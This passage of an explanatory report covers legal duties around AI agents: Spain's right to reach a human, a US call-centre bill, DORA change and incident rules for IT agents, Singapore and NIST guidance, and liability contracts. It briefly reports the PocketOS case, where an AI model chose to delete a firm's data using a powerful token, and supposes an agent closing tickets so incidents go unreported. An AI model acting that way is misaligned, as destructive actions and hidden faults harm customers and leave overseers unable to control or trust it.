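Spain gives customers a stronger right. Its law refers to an obligation to provide service by a person, not a machine, when the customer asks (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). The law covers basic services such as water, energy, transport and post, whatever the company's size, and other consumer businesses with at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in annual turnover or more than €43 million in assets. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. Companies may still use bots, and the law limits waiting times so that technology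 doesn't discourage complaints, according to Tirant's *SERVICIOS DE ATENCION* (2025).

The deadline for companies to adapt should be December 28, 2026. Monlex (2026) reports that the law's transitional clause allows twelve months from December 28, 2025, and this clause should prevail over the preamble, which mentions six. Monlex advises companies to let customers switch from the bot to a person at any point, including the start. A company whose agent waits for a second request, or asks for more details before transferring the customer, may therefore break the law while improving its containment rate.

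In the United States, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025, and GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) records its referral to a Senate committee. Companies would have to certify each year that they comply with its rules on disclosure and transfers, according to *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025), from Senator Gallego's office. The person who takes a transferred call would have to be in the United States because the bill also aims to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad. Customers could also ask to be transferred from a foreign employee to an American one.

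### Rules for IT operations

Little of consumer law applies to an agent that restarts servers. The AI Act's high-risk list includes some systems for critical infrastructure, but Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's draft guidelines limit this category to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The draft excludes systems used only for optimisation or cybersecurity. The agent that repairs the shop's checkout service is therefore very unlikely to be high-risk.

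Legal duties for AI agents in IT operations come mostly from rules on security and operational resilience, which apply to a change in a computer system whether a person or a program makes it. One example is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025.

DORA requires a bank to record, test, assess, approve, carry out and verify changes to its IT systems in a controlled way. An agent that rolls back a release at 3:30 a.m. is making such a change. The bank could probably approve some routine repairs in advance, if it had tested them and the software restricted the agent to them. A repair that the agent improvised would be much harder to defend.

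Banks also have to report major IT incidents to their supervisor. They must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An agent that restarts a failing payment service and closes the ticket could leave the bank unaware that it had something to report. The bank should therefore configure the agent to report any fault that might meet the reporting threshold to a person, even if the service has recovered.

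Under DORA, the bank remains fully responsible for meeting these duties even if it buys the agent from a vendor, and its management body has final responsibility for IT risk.

### Voluntary guidance from Singapore and NIST

The agentic AI framework from Singapore's IMDA is voluntary and gives companies direct advice. NIST was at an earlier stage in February 2026, when its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents that consisted mainly of questions for companies and researchers.

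| | Singapore's advice | NIST's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Give each agent its own identity and only the tools and data its task needs | How can a company apply least privilege if it can't predict what an agent will need to do? |
| Approval | Require a person's approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action | How can software link an approval to an identified person? |
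| Accountability | Divide duties among managers, technical teams, users and outside suppliers | How can a log trace an action back to the person who authorised it? |

A company can use Singapore's advice now, but NIST's questions show where it becomes difficult. A refund agent's permissions are easy to define because it needs the same few tools every day. An agent investigating an outage, however, may need a system that nobody expected. Granting it broad access in advance gives up least privilege, the principle of allowing only the access a task requires, but without that access the agent has to wait for a person.

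Voluntary guidance could still matter in court. When a case depends on whether a company took reasonable care, as *Moffatt* did, a customer's lawyer could cite published advice that the company ignored. A company that followed the advice could cite it in its defence.

### How contracts divide the loss

A customer who is wrongly refused a refund can claim it from the shop, regardless of the shop's contract with its software vendor. The contract matters afterwards, when the shop tries to recover its money from the vendor.

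A business may not recover much from the vendor when its AI agent makes a mistake. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. Suppose a shop's agent pays out $90,000 in 1,000 wrong refunds, and the shop can't get the money back from the customers. If the shop pays the vendor $24,000 a year and its contract has this cap, it can recover at most $24,000 and loses at least $66,000.

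Even that requires proof that the vendor broke a promise. A vendor that promised working software, but not correct refund decisions, may owe nothing. If the shop pays $0.99 per resolution, as Fin's customers do, and the contract only returns the fee when a resolution is bad, the shop gets back $990 for 1,000 bad resolutions.

The vendor could try to pass its share on to the company that developed the language model, but that contract is likely to have a cap too. The vendor would also have to show that the model caused the mistake. The fault might instead lie with the vendor's search program, which found an old policy, or with the shop, which never deleted it. Without a record of the versions and documents in use that day, none of them could prove much about the cause.

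The PocketOS deletion involved even more companies. Anthropic's model chose the action, Cursor's program let it run, PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file, and Railway deleted the data immediately. The car rental firms that temporarily lost their bookings had a contract with PocketOS, but not necessarily with the other three. If California law applied, none of the four could defend itself by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously, but each could try to show that another was more at fault. The rulings on chatbots give little guidance on how a court would divide the loss, because each concerned a single company's responsibility to the public.

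A buyer can reduce this uncertainty by asking for promises that are easy to test, such as that the software will reject every refund above $100. If the contract says only that "the agent will handle refunds accurately," the buyer and vendor could argue about what accuracy means and whose policy was unclear. Even with a testable promise, the buyer still has to negotiate a liability cap high enough to cover the loss.
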